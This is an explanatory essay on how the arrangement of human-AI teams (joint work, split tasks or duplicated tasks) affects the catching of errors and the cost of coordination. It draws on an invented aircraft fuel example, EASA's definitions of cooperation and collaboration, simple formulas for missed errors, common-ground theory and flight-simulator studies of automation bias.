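# How the structure of human-AI teams affects error detection and coordination

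## Working together and working apart: the arrangements compared

Human-AI teaming is the study and design of work that people and AI systems share. Pilots work with flight software, radiologists with programs that mark suspicious areas on an X-ray, and air traffic controllers with tools that predict an aircraft's path. The designer of such work has to decide whether the person and the program will go through the job together, step by step, or work separately until someone combines the results. The choice affects which mistakes they catch and how much effort they spend on coordination. Researchers have studied both arrangements but seldom compared them, and they use the word "team" for nearly all of them.

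The glossary of *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, broadly defines a human-AI team as at least one person and at least one AI system "requiring collaboration and coordination to achieve successful task completion". The definition doesn't specify whether the partners work at the same time or whether either sees what the other is doing. The glossary defines a team of people more narrowly, as members who "interact dynamically, interdependently, and adaptively" toward a common goal and who each have an assigned role. A radiologist and a program that read the same X-ray independently would probably not meet the narrower definition, and whether they meet the broader one depends on what counts as "collaboration". A finding about "human-AI teams" may therefore concern partners that interact or partners that work separately, and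 readers can tell which only from the study's procedure.

### Joint work, split tasks and duplicated tasks

In joint work, a person and a machine work on the same task at the same time toward a shared goal, and each adjusts to what the other does. In divided work, they work separately and someone combines their results afterwards. Divided work uses either split tasks, where each partner does a different part of the job, or duplicated tasks, where each does the whole job independently. Duplicated tasks end with reconciliation, in which someone compares the two answers, settles any disagreement and adopts one result.

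An invented example shows how these arrangements differ when something goes wrong. A pilot and a program have to work out how much fuel to load. The flight will burn 12,000 kg and needs another 4,000 kg in reserve, so the aircraft must leave with 16,000 kg. The fuel record shows 6,600 already in the tanks. That figure is in pounds, or about 3,000 kg, so the right amount to load is about 13,000 kg. But the program treats the 6,600 as kilograms, subtracts it from 16,000 and gets 9,400 kg. If that much is loaded, the aircraft will leave with about 12,400 kg, which is enough for the trip but leaves only about 400 kg in reserve.

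Suppose first that the two build the figure together. The program puts "6,600 kg in tanks" on the screen, and the pilot sees the entry before anything else depends on it. A pilot who remembers landing with about three tonnes can object, and the correction takes a few seconds. If the pilot lets the entry pass, both partners work from the same wrong starting point, and joint work offers little further chance of catching the mistake. The subtraction is correct, the later steps follow from the earlier ones, and there is no second figure to compare with the result.

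With split tasks, the pilot works out the 16,000 kg that the flight needs while the program works out how much fuel is in the tanks. However careful the pilot is, this work does not check the fuel record. The mistake gets through when someone subtracts one number from the other. A check at that point could stop it. For example, the program could have to display the original entry, with its unit, beside the figure it hands over. A pilot might also notice that 6,600 kg is implausibly high for an aircraft that has just flown in. Without such a check, nobody reviews either part. In return, the arrangement requires little coordination, because the partners need to agree only on what each will hand over and in what form.

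With duplicated tasks, the pilot reads the record correctly and calculates 13,000 kg, while the program calculates 9,400 kg. The 3,600 kg gap shows that at least one figure is wrong, but not which one or where the mistake is, so people can still reconcile the figures badly. Someone who splits the difference loads 11,200 kg, which is 1,800 kg short, and someone who assumes that computers are better at arithmetic loads 9,400 kg. To find the mix-up with pounds, someone has to go back through both calculations.

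Another difficulty is that the pilot and the program will rarely assume exactly the same winds, so their totals will nearly always differ a little. Somebody has to decide how large a gap should stop the refuelling, since a limit of 50 kg would cause many pointless delays and a limit of 4,000 kg would let this mistake through.

Duplication also fails if the pilot misreads the record in the same way, because two figures of 9,400 kg look like confirmation. These are correlated errors, which two partners make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Here the cause is a badly labelled record that both of them used. The more often this happens, the less protection a second calculation gives.

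### The European regulator's version of the distinction

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written a related distinction into its guidance on AI. It sorts AI systems into levels: Level 1 assists a human, Level 2 is human-AI teaming and Level 3 is advanced automation. Level 2 has two parts, which EASA defines in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine-learning applications, a document that EASA (2024) published in March 2024. Level 2A is human-AI cooperation. The system's role in cooperation, EASA writes, is to "help the end user accomplish his or her own goal". Level 2B is human-AI collaboration, in which the two partners "work together and jointly to achieve a predefined shared goal". EASA calls their way of solving problems "co-constructive", meaning that they build the solution between them. EASA attaches several further differences to the two levels:

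| | Level 2A: cooperation | Level 2B: collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation of tasks | Predefined | Can change in real time |
| Shared situation awareness | Not implied | Implied |
| Communication | Not a "paramount" capability | "Paramount" |
| Authority of the user | Full | Partial |
| Example | The pilot decides on an approach and the system configures the aircraft for it | A virtual co-pilot shares tasks with the pilot and communicates in natural language |

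EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval. At Level 2A, the pilot can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At Level 2B, the system makes some decisions relatively independently, but the pilot can still intervene. EASA keeps the familiar phrase "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading, but notes that an AI system has only a representation of the situation.

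Level 2B resembles joint work but differs from it because EASA allows a task to go to the user or to the system, "but not both at the same time". In EASA's own example of collaboration, the pilot and the system descend the aircraft together, with the shared goal of managing the flight profile. The system controls the speed, while the pilot controls the attitude and trim and does not interfere with the throttles. They share the goal but divide the tasks. Importantly, they also work from a common picture of the situation and can trade tasks as they go. Duplicated tasks are harder to classify. If a pilot and a program each calculated the fuel total, they would seem to break the rule, unless the pilot's calculation counted as a separate task of checking.

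Drogoul and Palanque (2024), in *Collaboration with Automation*, an article in the air-traffic magazine *HindSight*, explain the difference more simply. In their account, AI and humans cooperate when they work together "but with distinct goals", and collaborate when they work towards the same goal. They cite EASA's 2023 roadmap, but EASA's concept paper supports only their account of collaboration. In the concept paper, cooperation means that the system helps the user reach the user's goal. A fuel program with a distinct goal, such as keeping the aircraft as light as possible, would fit that definition poorly. Perhaps Drogoul and Palanque mean distinct sub-goals, which would fit a fixed allocation of tasks, but EASA does not define cooperation that way.

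EASA has since issued two further proposals. The first, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, was published in November 2025 and contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the European Union's AI Act. It covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The rulemaking builds on Issue 02, according to its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment, mainly to add Level 3 and further AI techniques.

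The 2024 distinction appears to have survived both. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still describes Level 2 as "human-AI cooperation or collaboration", but does not repeat the definitions of 2A and 2B. The paper is therefore better evidence for the labels than for the exact wording. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on Proposed Issue 03, reports the same contrast between the user's goal and a shared goal. However, it applies "human-AI teaming" only to Level 2B, whereas Issue 02 used the phrase for both parts of Level 2. A blog post is weak evidence for a regulator's precise terms, and this change calls for particular caution. EASA's September paper still presents the notice and Issue 03 as proposals.

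### Three questions that the labels run together

Terms such as "cooperation", "collaboration" and "teaming" tend to cover three things at once: who does which part, when each partner sees the other's work, and who settles disagreements. These can vary separately. The National Academies similarly distinguish how much of a task the AI system does, when it has control, how detailed its instructions must be and how authority is distributed. Their distinction about timing concerns control, but when one partner sees the other's work may matter just as much for catching errors.

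The division of work between person and program can change during a job. For example, the program could take over the whole fuel calculation when the pilot is busy. The National Academies call this adaptable automation if the pilot makes the switch and adaptive automation if the system does. A pilot who makes the switch can prepare for it, but a pilot under pressure may be too busy to make it. Comparisons so far have generally favoured adaptable automation, though the National Academies' report describes the research as limited.

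Timing is easy to overlook because it can change while the division of labour stays the same. Suppose that pilot and program both calculate the full fuel total, but the program's 9,400 kg is already on the screen when the pilot starts. Both still do the whole task, but the pilot is now checking a figure and may stop looking for mistakes once it seems reasonable. Hiding the program's figure until the pilot has finished makes the second calculation independent again. EASA's conference paper proposes that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the paper proposes qualification in proportion to the risk.

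The last question is who settles disagreements. Besides the human or the machine, a dispatcher could choose between the two fuel totals, or the team could follow a fixed rule, such as always loading the larger amount. That rule would put 13,000 kg in the tanks and avert the danger even if nobody discovered the misread pounds, but it would make the aircraft too heavy if the mistake ran the other way. Drogoul and Palanque describe a scale of seven relationships, along which control, authority and responsibility move from the human to the system. The middle relationship is between two equal partners, who can each delegate tasks to the other and monitor the result, so it is unclear which of them would settle the fuel dispute. Drogoul and Palanque expect EASA's approach to allow only the first three relationships in the coming years, all of which leave authority with the human.

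### Errors, error detection and coordination

Research on automation names two ways people fail to catch a machine's mistakes. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not report it. A pilot makes this error by not checking the fuel record because the program, which normally warns about mismatched units, gave no warning. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. The pilot who loads 9,400 kg while a record marked "lb" lies open on the desk makes this error.

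Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, and it can produce both kinds of error. Flight-simulation experiments have measured how often this happens. Social loafing is a reduction in individual effort when responsibility for a task is shared, and it can begin before the machine has produced anything. A pilot who knows that the program will also calculate the total may work less carefully as a result. Hiding the program's answer keeps the pilot from copying it but does not remove the temptation to make less effort.

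Error detection means that one of the partners, or the procedure that combines their work, reveals a mistake in time for someone to correct it. An experimenter can measure it by planting known mistakes and counting how many the participants find. The time they take also matters, because people who work with automated systems tend to be slower to detect a problem and slower to understand it once they have, according to the National Academies' glossary. A study that plants errors only in the machine's output cannot measure how often the machine would catch the person's errors.

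A count of mistakes found should be reported with a count of false alarms, since a pilot who rejected every figure would catch every mistake but also reject every correct figure. Drogoul and Palanque describe a machine-vision program that looks for debris on runways. Its best accuracy was 93.81%, which they translate as one error for every 16 objects. They also report that it found 1,566 objects, missed 215 and reported 134 where there was nothing. It therefore missed about 12% of the objects on the runway, roughly one in eight, and about 8% of its alarms were false. A single accuracy figure can hide the kind of error that matters most, and the same is true when a person checks a program.

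The National Academies adopt a definition of coordination as managing dependencies between activities, including the timing of joint decisions. In the fuel example, nobody can subtract the tank figure until it is ready, and both partners must mean the same thing by it. To measure coordination, researchers can count messages and delays, time the work, or ask participants how demanding it was. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops two rating scales, one for perceived cooperativity and one for the perception of teaming. These ratings capture people's impressions, so a pilot could rate the cooperation highly and still load too little fuel.

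The arrangements also require coordination at different times. In joint work, the partners spend effort on it throughout, because they must maintain common ground, meaning what each knows, and knows that the other knows, about the goal, the situation and each other's actions. When they split a task, they do much of the coordination beforehand, by agreeing on the parts and how they will fit together. When they duplicate a task, each partner does the whole job and then they reconcile their answers, so a study that measures only the time until both have answers leaves out the time spent on reconciliation.

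## What theory predicts about missed errors and coordination

For duplicated tasks, simple arithmetic predicts which errors a team will miss and what would reduce them. Split tasks require only slightly more complex calculations. Nobody has a comparable formula for joint work, where theory mainly describes what partners must know about each other and what happens when they don't.

### Duplicated tasks: two checkers and a decision

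Let p be the share of errors that the person misses, q the share that the machine misses, and J the share that both miss. If their misses are unrelated, J is simply p times q, so two partners who each miss 10% of errors will both miss 1%. If they tend to miss the same errors, J is larger:

J = pq + c√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here c is the correlation between the two partners' misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 only if both partners miss exactly the same errors. For partners who each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.3 raises J from 1% to 3.7%.

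One partner alone catches a further share of the errors, equal to p + q − 2J, and what happens to these depends on reconciliation. If reconciliation sides with the lone catcher a share r of the time, the team misses

M = J + (1 − r)(p + q − 2J)

If two partners each miss 10% of errors, their misses are unrelated, and r = 0.7, then they both miss the same 1% of errors, and exactly one of them misses another 18%. Reconciliation reaches the wrong answer on 30% of that 18%, which is 5.4% of all errors, so M is 6.4%. With c = 0.3, both miss 3.7%, exactly one misses 12.6%, and M rises to about 7.5%. The table gives M for other values.

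| Share of lone catches upheld (r) | c = 0 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.7 | 6.4% | 7.5% | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| 0.9 | 2.8% | 5.0% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 10.0% |

At r = 0.5, the terms in J cancel and M becomes (p + q)/2. Two equally good checkers then do no better than one, whatever the correlation, because the team keeps half of the errors that only the machine caught but loses half of those that only the person caught, and the two amounts are equal.

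Correlation matters more as reconciliation improves. Each extra percentage point of jointly missed errors adds 2r − 1 points to M, which is 0.4 of a point at r = 0.7 and a full point at r = 1. An organisation that settles disagreements badly therefore gains little from making its two checkers more independent and would do better to improve reconciliation first.

It also matters who decides. Millot and Vanderhaegen (2008), in *Toward Cooperative and Human Error-Tolerant Systems*, distinguish a vertical structure, in which the human makes every decision and can ask the machine for advice, from a horizontal one, in which both have the same rank and a coordinating level allocates tasks between them. In a vertical structure, the person will presumably uphold all of their own objections, so the result depends on how many of the machine's lone objections they accept. With equal miss rates, r = 0.7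 describes a person who accepts 40% of them. If the person ignores them all, r falls to 0.5 and M returns to 10%, the same as for the person alone.

Unequal partners need better reconciliation than equal ones. Suppose the person misses 20% of errors and the machine 5%, and their misses are unrelated. Settling disagreements by coin toss would leave 12.5% of errors missed, which is much worse than the machine alone. To beat the machine, whoever reconciles the answers must side with the partner who caught the error more than about 83% of the time when only one did. Always believing the machine would only reach that threshold, because the machine makes about 83% of these one-sided catches. If the misses are correlated (c = 0.3), the threshold rises to about 92%. A weaker human checker can still add something, but only if whoever reconciles the answers can recognise the few cases in which the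 person is right and the machine is wrong.

### Where correlated errors come from

The partners in the fuel example shared a badly labelled record. Training can also lead partners to miss the same errors, because a program that learns from people's past answers may learn to overlook what they overlooked. But misses can correlate even when the partners share nothing except the cases, because some errors are harder for anyone to see.

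Suppose that 90% of errors are easy and 10% are hard, and that each partner misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each partner then misses 10% of all errors. If their misses are independent within each group, both partners miss the same error 3.25% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall. The correlation c is therefore 0.25. Having the partners work separately would not change this, because both find the same errors hard. To lower the correlation, a designer needs partners who find different errors hard. Experiments on diagnosis and inspection have measured how much human and AI errors overlap.

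If two partners each miss 10% of errors and r = 0.7, having opposite weaknesses lowers M only from 6.4% to 6%, even in the best case, where they never miss the same error. The gain is small because most of the misses come from reconciliation.

The formula suits checks that end in "error" or "no error". A calculation can go wrong in many ways, so two wrong totals may still differ and give the team another chance to notice a mistake. But the difference may be too small to arouse suspicion. In the fuel example, a pilot who read the tanks correctly but forgot the 4,000 kg reserve would request 9,000 kg. The program, having misread the pounds, would give a total of 9,400 kg. The team could easily attribute the 400 kg gap to different wind assumptions, although both totals are thousands of kilograms short.

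### False alarms and the work of reconciliation

The simplest way to raise r is to accept every objection, even if only one partner makes it. M then falls to J, the lowest value the two partners can reach together. However, the team also accepts every mistaken objection.

Imagine 1,000 fuel figures, of which 50 are wrong. Each partner misses 10% of the wrong figures and objects to 5% of the right ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. The outcome depends on how the team treats lone objections:

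| Treatment of lone objections | Wrong figures missed, out of 50 | Right figures rejected, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| No second checker | 5 | about 48 |
| Accept all | 0.5 | about 93 |
| Dismiss all | 9.5 | about 2 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | about 48 |
| Investigate, upholding 70% of the justified and 20% of the mistaken | 3.2 | about 20 |

Accepting every objection lets through 4.5 fewer wrong figures than a single checker does, but leads to about 45 more rejections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss and a rejection each do. It probably is when a miss would let an aircraft leave with too little fuel, but less clearly so when each rejection means an invasive medical test. Only investigating objections results in both fewer misses and fewer rejections than the single checker, because it is the only treatment in the table that separates justified objections from mistaken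 ones.

Reconciliation may deteriorate because most disagreements are false alarms. With the same numbers, the two partners disagree about 99 figures, and only nine of those are wrong. Whoever settles the disagreements may start to dismiss lone objections out of habit, and this temptation grows as errors become rarer. Dismissing all of them would be correct about 91% of the time, but the team would miss nearly twice as many wrong figures as one checker working alone.

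Resolving those 99 disagreements adds coordination work, on top of doing the whole job twice. In breast screening, a consensus meeting may do this. A manager could try to save time by choosing two checkers who disagree less often, but a high rate of agreement may mean either that both are accurate or that both are wrong in the same way. With c = 0.3, correlation reduces the share of wrong figures the partners disagree on from 18% to 12.6%, and the team misses more errors.

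Social loafing affects p in the formula. If r is still 0.7, misses are still unrelated, and the machine still misses 10% of errors, the team loses its whole advantage over one careful checker once the person's miss rate reaches about 21%. That is about twice the person's earlier rate, so a slight loss of care won't make duplication useless.

### Split tasks: errors where the parts meet

When tasks are split, neither partner checks the other's part. If a share w of the errors falls in the person's part, the team misses wp + (1 − w)q of all errors, a weighted average of the two miss rates. Two partners who each miss 10% therefore still miss 10% together. An error that one partner misses can be caught only if it shows where the parts meet. If a check at that point catches a share d of the missed errors, the team's miss rate is multiplied by 1 − d. The check would have to catch 36% of them to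 match the 6.4% that duplication achieved at r = 0.7, but each part would be done only once.

Splitting a task lets the designer give each partner the part it does best, an advantage that an average hides. Suppose the person misses 2% of errors in the flight plan and 20% in the tank records, the machine does the reverse, and errors are equally common in both. The team then misses 2% of errors with the right split and 20% with the wrong one. If both partners do everything, reconciliation at r = 0.7 leaves the team missing about 6.8%, because it often overrules the partner who is better at that kind of error. Duplication does better than the right split only when r exceeds about 0.92.

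A lighter workload may also improve each partner's performance. Millot and Vanderhaegen describe experiments with SPECTRA, a simulation platform at the University of Valenciennes. Air traffic controllers using it could share conflicts, cases where planes may come closer than the rules allow, with a decision-support program. Fifteen controllers, six of them inexperienced, worked in heavy traffic with 54 conflicts. They detected 97% of the conflicts allocated to them with the program and 89% without it. Of those they detected, they dealt correctly with 83% when alone, 88% when they decided which conflicts to hand over and 95% when the program decided.

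The controllers' results improved without anyone checking their work, plausibly because each controller had less to do. That may not be the whole reason, since the program could detect all the conflicts, though it could resolve only those between two planes. Results were best when the machine controlled the allocation, contrary to the general preference for adaptable automation that the National Academies reported. Millot and Vanderhaegen's results cover only 15 controllers and have no margins of error, so they can't settle which approach is better.

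Splitting a task also creates new errors. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) discuss two researchers who each write half of a paper and combine the halves only at the end. Klein and colleagues call this parallel rather than joint activity, because neither researcher's work affects the other's while they are writing. Even if each half is sound, the whole paper may fail if the researchers have used the same word for different things.

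Their account of a talk in Vienna shows how such a mismatch can go unnoticed. Gary had given a talk in Scotland and asked his colleague Dave to give it again in Vienna. At Gary's request, a production associate, Veronica, sent Dave "the presentation". Gary meant everything he had used, but Veronica took it to mean the slide file, so she didn't send the handouts for an exercise. Dave didn't know the handouts existed, so he didn't ask for them, and Gary took his silence to mean that he had everything he needed. They discovered the gap the day before Dave was due to leave, when Gary happened to stop by and found him trying to create new materials.

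Klein and colleagues call this pattern the "Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown". One partner wrongly believes that another knows something. The other doesn't know there is anything to ask about and stays silent, which the first takes as confirmation. A machine can easily be the silent partner. If its designers never gave the fuel program a way to flag a doubtful unit, the pilot can make an omission error because the program raised no warning, without carelessness on either side.

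Even tasks that are divided up need some coordination. Drawing on earlier research, Klein and colleagues list four burdens: waiting for someone else to finish, managing the handoff, continuing in the wrong direction until hearing of a change, and tracing a fault when several parties are involved. More partners add more handoffs. In a 400-metre relay, for example, 24 runners would lose more time passing the baton than they gained by being fresh.

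### Joint work: what the partners have to maintain

*Cooperative work* (Schmidt, 1991) distinguishes three reasons people need partners. Augmentative cooperation adds capacity when a job is too large for one worker. Integrative cooperation combines different specialities. In debative cooperation, partners apply their own approaches to the same problem and argue about the answers, so that one can correct another's weaknesses.

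Of the three purposes, only debate is meant to find mistakes. Teams formed for extra capacity or extra specialities usually split the task, and any improvement in error detection is a by-product. Partners can debate while they build an answer together, or work independently first and then reconcile their answers. A designer who buys a program for its capacity but expects it to act as a critic has confused two purposes, and may have left the person no time to argue with it.

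Jean-Michel Hoc, a French cognitive psychologist, studied how cooperation proceeds from moment to moment. He and Patrick Millot proposed a definition that Millot and Vanderhaegen repeat. Two agents cooperate if each pursues goals and can interfere with the other, and if each tries to detect and manage that interference to make the other's work easier. Interference can help or harm. A pilot who objects to the program's tank figure interferes in this sense, as does a program that takes over a conflict from an overloaded controller.

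Hoc placed this activity on three levels. Cooperation in action deals with what is happening now, such as the entry that has just appeared on the screen. Cooperation in planning maintains what he called a common frame of reference, a shared view of the situation, the goals, the plan and who is doing what. Meta-cooperation, the slowest level, consists of what partners learn about each other and how they work together. For example, a pilot may have learned from experience that the program treats every unlabelled figure as kilograms.

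The levels suggest that different errors need different kinds of contact between the partners. To catch a slip in the current step, someone has to be watching at that moment. If the destination has changed but the program is still calculating fuel for the old one, the partners need to compare plans, because each step will look correct to someone checking only the steps. A pilot who knows how the program usually behaves can concentrate on the entries most likely to be wrong.

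In AMANDA, a French air traffic control project, engineers tried to build the common frame of reference into a display. The controller and a decision-support program shared this "common work space", which showed the problems they had to solve together. Millot and Vanderhaegen report that it made interference easier to manage and improved the quality of the controllers' activity, and they conclude from the air traffic control experiments that the partners need a common frame of reference. They report no error rates for AMANDA, so their findings are evidence about coordination more than about error detection.

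### Common ground and its demands on a machine

Klein and colleagues build on Herbert Clark's work on conversation. Two people who talk to each other must take turns, follow what the other means and notice when they have misunderstood. Klein and colleagues argue that other joint activities make similar demands, and name two criteria for such an activity. The parties must intend to work together, and what each does must depend on what the other does. Effective coordination then has three requirements:

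- The partners can predict each other's actions reasonably well.
- They have enough common ground.
- They can redirect each other when conditions change.

In this account, common ground is a process of testing and repairing mutual understanding, which erodes as the work goes on. Partners receive different information and interpret it differently, so no procedure can prevent every breakdown, and they have to keep looking for signs of one. Klein and colleagues add a "Basic Compact", a usually tacit agreement to support the coordination, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out.

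Partners working side by side can still give each other false reassurance. In a flight simulation that Klein and colleagues recount, researchers introduced a fuel leak in one wing, and the crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make the wing lighter and the aircraft harder to handle, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no, which made the captain more confident that the gauge was faulty. The aircraft was handling poorly, but the first officer could keep it level and assumed that the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

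To take part in such work, according to Klein and colleagues, a machine must also understand and accept the joint goals and its own role, signal its status and intentions, interpret its human partners' signals and be able to renegotiate goals when the situation changes. They give an example in which a machine falls short. A pilot has programmed the altitude limits for an approach when air traffic control changes the runway. The pilot enters the new runway and expects the limits to stay in force, as a human colleague would. The software deletes them, and the only sign is that two indications vanish from the display. In a simulator study by Sarter and Woods, four of 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what had happened. Of the other 14, 12 noticed too late to recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

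Klein and colleagues judged in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the Basic Compact. Their example was a navigation service that could find the fastest route but not the least confusing one, which depends on what the driver already knows. This example is now dated, since a current language model can ask a driver which landmarks are familiar. Their worry about adaptation is less dated. A machine that adjusts to its user becomes harder to predict, so it may do better on one requirement but worse on another.

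The theory has a weakness as a source of predictions. After almost any coordination failure, an investigator can find something that one partner wrongly assumed the other knew. Klein and colleagues chose cases where common ground had broken down, which can't show how often it breaks down or how often partners work well without much of it. Koschmann and LeBaron (2003), in *Reconsidering Common Ground*, tried to use Clark's theory to analyze a recorded exchange during abdominal surgery and ran into difficulties. If researchers have trouble identifying common ground in a recording of one operation, they will have more trouble measuring how much a pilot and a program share.

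### How visible reasoning catches errors and spreads them

In the fuel example, joint work let the pilot object to the tank entry before anything else depended on it. Visible reasoning should also raise r, because the partner who objects can point to the step that is wrong.

But it may also raise c. A person who has just followed a plausible line of reasoning will find it harder to think of another, and both partners can end up reasoning from a mistake once it enters their common frame of reference. Automation bias would add to the effect.

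Applied to two partners who can see each other's work, the formula for duplicated tasks gives a rough idea of how much extra correlation a team could tolerate. Suppose that visible reasoning raises r from 0.7 to 0.95 and that each partner still misses 10% of errors overall. Joint work then misses fewer errors than two independent checkers, who miss 6.4%, as long as the correlation c stays below about 0.56. At that limit, each partner would also miss 60% of the errors that the other missed. If visible reasoning raised r only to 0.75, the limit on c would fall to about 0.2.

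The values are invented, and the comparison leaves out time, which favours joint work when errors are harder to correct later. It still shows that an experiment would have to count both the errors that partners correct for each other and the errors that one partner would have caught alone but accepted after seeing the other's work. A researcher who counts only the corrected errors will find that seeing the reasoning helps, and will miss the errors it lets through.

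Klein and colleagues allow for a compromise, because they do not require partners to know and think the same things. They suggest that different perspectives may improve performance, since the partners have to reconcile them. In the fuel example, the pilot and the program could share the goal, the units and the current state of the flight while estimating the tank contents from separate sources. They would then understand each other but could still make different errors.

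### Can a machine share a goal?

Some critics think it is a mistake to describe people and machines as partners. Klein and colleagues summarise the computer scientist William Clancey's argument that true collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that lets a participant have a personal project, not merely a task. Machines pursue goals their designers constructed for them, so Clancey preferred to call them assistants. The philosophers Philipp Schmidt and Sophie Loidolt (2023) also object to a single idea of partnership, and propose separate categories for coordination, collaboration, cooperation and social partnership between people and machines.

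The usual reply is that a team can function without goals in this full sense. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) name two keys to a cooperative relationship, which are observability, where users can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and directability, where they can redirect it fluently when they see a need to intervene. On this view, mutual predictability and the ability to redirect each other are enough for practical purposes. Hoc and Millot's definition supports this view, since it requires goals that can interfere but not a shared goal. Even people can coordinate without a common goal, as Klein and colleagues observe of motorway drivers, who mostly just want to arrive safely.

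Klein and colleagues have some sympathy with Clancey but do not go quite so far. They keep the vocabulary of teamwork because it may help designers avoid unpleasant surprises, but they still require a machine to understand and accept joint goals.

The reply seems right about catching the machine's errors. A pilot can catch them if they can see the tank entry, predict what the program will do with it and change it, and the program's inner life makes no difference. But a perfectly predictable and directable program will load 9,400 kg if the pilot mistakenly tells it to. To catch the pilot's errors, the program needs some representation of what the pilot is trying to achieve, such as arriving with the reserve intact, and a rule for flagging instructions that conflict with that goal. This requires more than directability but less than a personal project.

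The 2010 emergency on Qantas Flight 32 shows the limits of a machine without such a representation. After an engine broke apart, the Airbus A380's monitoring system presented the crew with a long series of alerts and actions. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) notes that the system often directed the crew to repeat the same actions while a fuel leak was putting the aircraft further out of balance. The monitoring logic could not take the wider situation into account, so the pilots eventually set the list aside and worked out for themselves which systems still functioned. This let them plan a successful landing.

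### Predictions by arrangement and type of error

This table's predictions for duplicated and split tasks follow largely from the arithmetic. The predictions for joint work rest on argument and individual cases, so experiments could overturn them more easily.

| Type of error | Duplicated tasks | Split tasks | Joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner makes a slip | It appears as a disagreement, but reconciliation may back the wrong answer | It gets through unless it shows where the parts meet | The other partner can catch it at once; if not, later steps build on it |
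| The machine fails to report a problem | The person can find it by searching independently | Nobody looks again | The person may take silence as reassurance |
| The machine gives wrong advice | It conflicts with the person's own answer | It enters the result with the rest of the machine's part | The person can question the reasoning or be persuaded by it |
| A source that both partners use is wrong | If both accept it, their agreement looks like confirmation | The partner who handles that part is the only safeguard | It may become part of the common frame of reference |
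| The partners mean different things by the same figure or word | It may produce a disagreement that is hard to trace | This is the typical failure, and it occurs at the handoff | The partners can repair it if they notice it |
| A partner objects to something correct | False alarms rise if the team accepts every lone objection | The objection stands, because nobody gives a second opinion | Discussion can remove it quickly, but can also remove justified objections |
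| Main coordination cost | Doing the work twice and settling disagreements | Agreeing on the parts and managing handoffs | Maintaining common ground throughout |

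## Flight-simulation experiments on catching the machine's errors

In a flight simulator, researchers can decide in advance when the machine will be wrong and then count how many people notice. Two sets of American experiments did this in the 1990s. In one, students monitored instruments with an aid that sometimes missed an event or gave wrong advice. In the other, airline pilots planned routes around storms with software that proposed a poor route in one case. Both show how well people catch a machine's errors, but neither counted how often the machine caught human errors.

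### Monitoring instruments with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, wanted to know whether people miss more when an automated aid monitors the instruments with them. She describes the monitoring experiments in *Automation*, a final report to NASA from the late 1990s.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with their aircraft's symbol. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students had a monitoring aid, which displayed a message when either of these events occurred and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events and give wrong advice, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of the 100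 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, gave no message for six and gave wrong advice on six.

The students and the aid watched for the same events, so the arrangement resembles duplicated tasks, but the students could see the aid's messages while deciding what to do, and nobody asked them for an independent answer first. The unaided group shows what independent observers would have caught.

Of the six events that the aid did not report, students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 (3%), while students with it missed 2.44 (41%). The events were easy to see, so the aided students missed them because they were waiting for the aid to report them, not because the events were difficult to detect.

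Even so, the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Skitka's averages show where the difference came from:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 with no message | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 with wrong advice | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka doesn't report the "about 6", which is the unaided total minus the two rows above it. The unaided students presumably got these events right because they had no wrong advice to follow. The aid therefore led to about 11 more correct responses when it worked and about 6 fewer when it failed.

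Someone who obeyed every message would have scored 88, so the aided students did less than one event better than the aid alone. They made up for between five and six of its 12 failures but responded wrongly, or not at all, to about five of its 88 correct messages. This is augmentation, because they beat the unaided students, but hardly any synergy. If they had followed the correct messages and still watched the instruments as carefully as the unaided group, they would have scored about 95.

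The same data show that each correct message added about 0.13 of a correct response on average, while each failure removed about 0.52. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would start to do more harm than good at a failure rate of roughly 20%, compared with 12% in the experiment. But people would probably start to ignore an aid that failed so often. The estimate also treats all events as equally important, which would be wrong if the aid tended to fail in emergencies.

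In her discussion, Skitka gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, but a mean of 2.44 misses implies 59%. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because it fits the total of 88.67, whereas 65% would make the total about 89. The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion, since the unaided students noticed 97% of the same events. Any response, even pressing the wrong button, counted as noticing the event, so these percentages can't be compared directly with accuracy on the other 88.

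The aid did not seem to free the students' attention for other work. They found the task as difficult as the unaided group did, reported the same effort and tracked the target no better.

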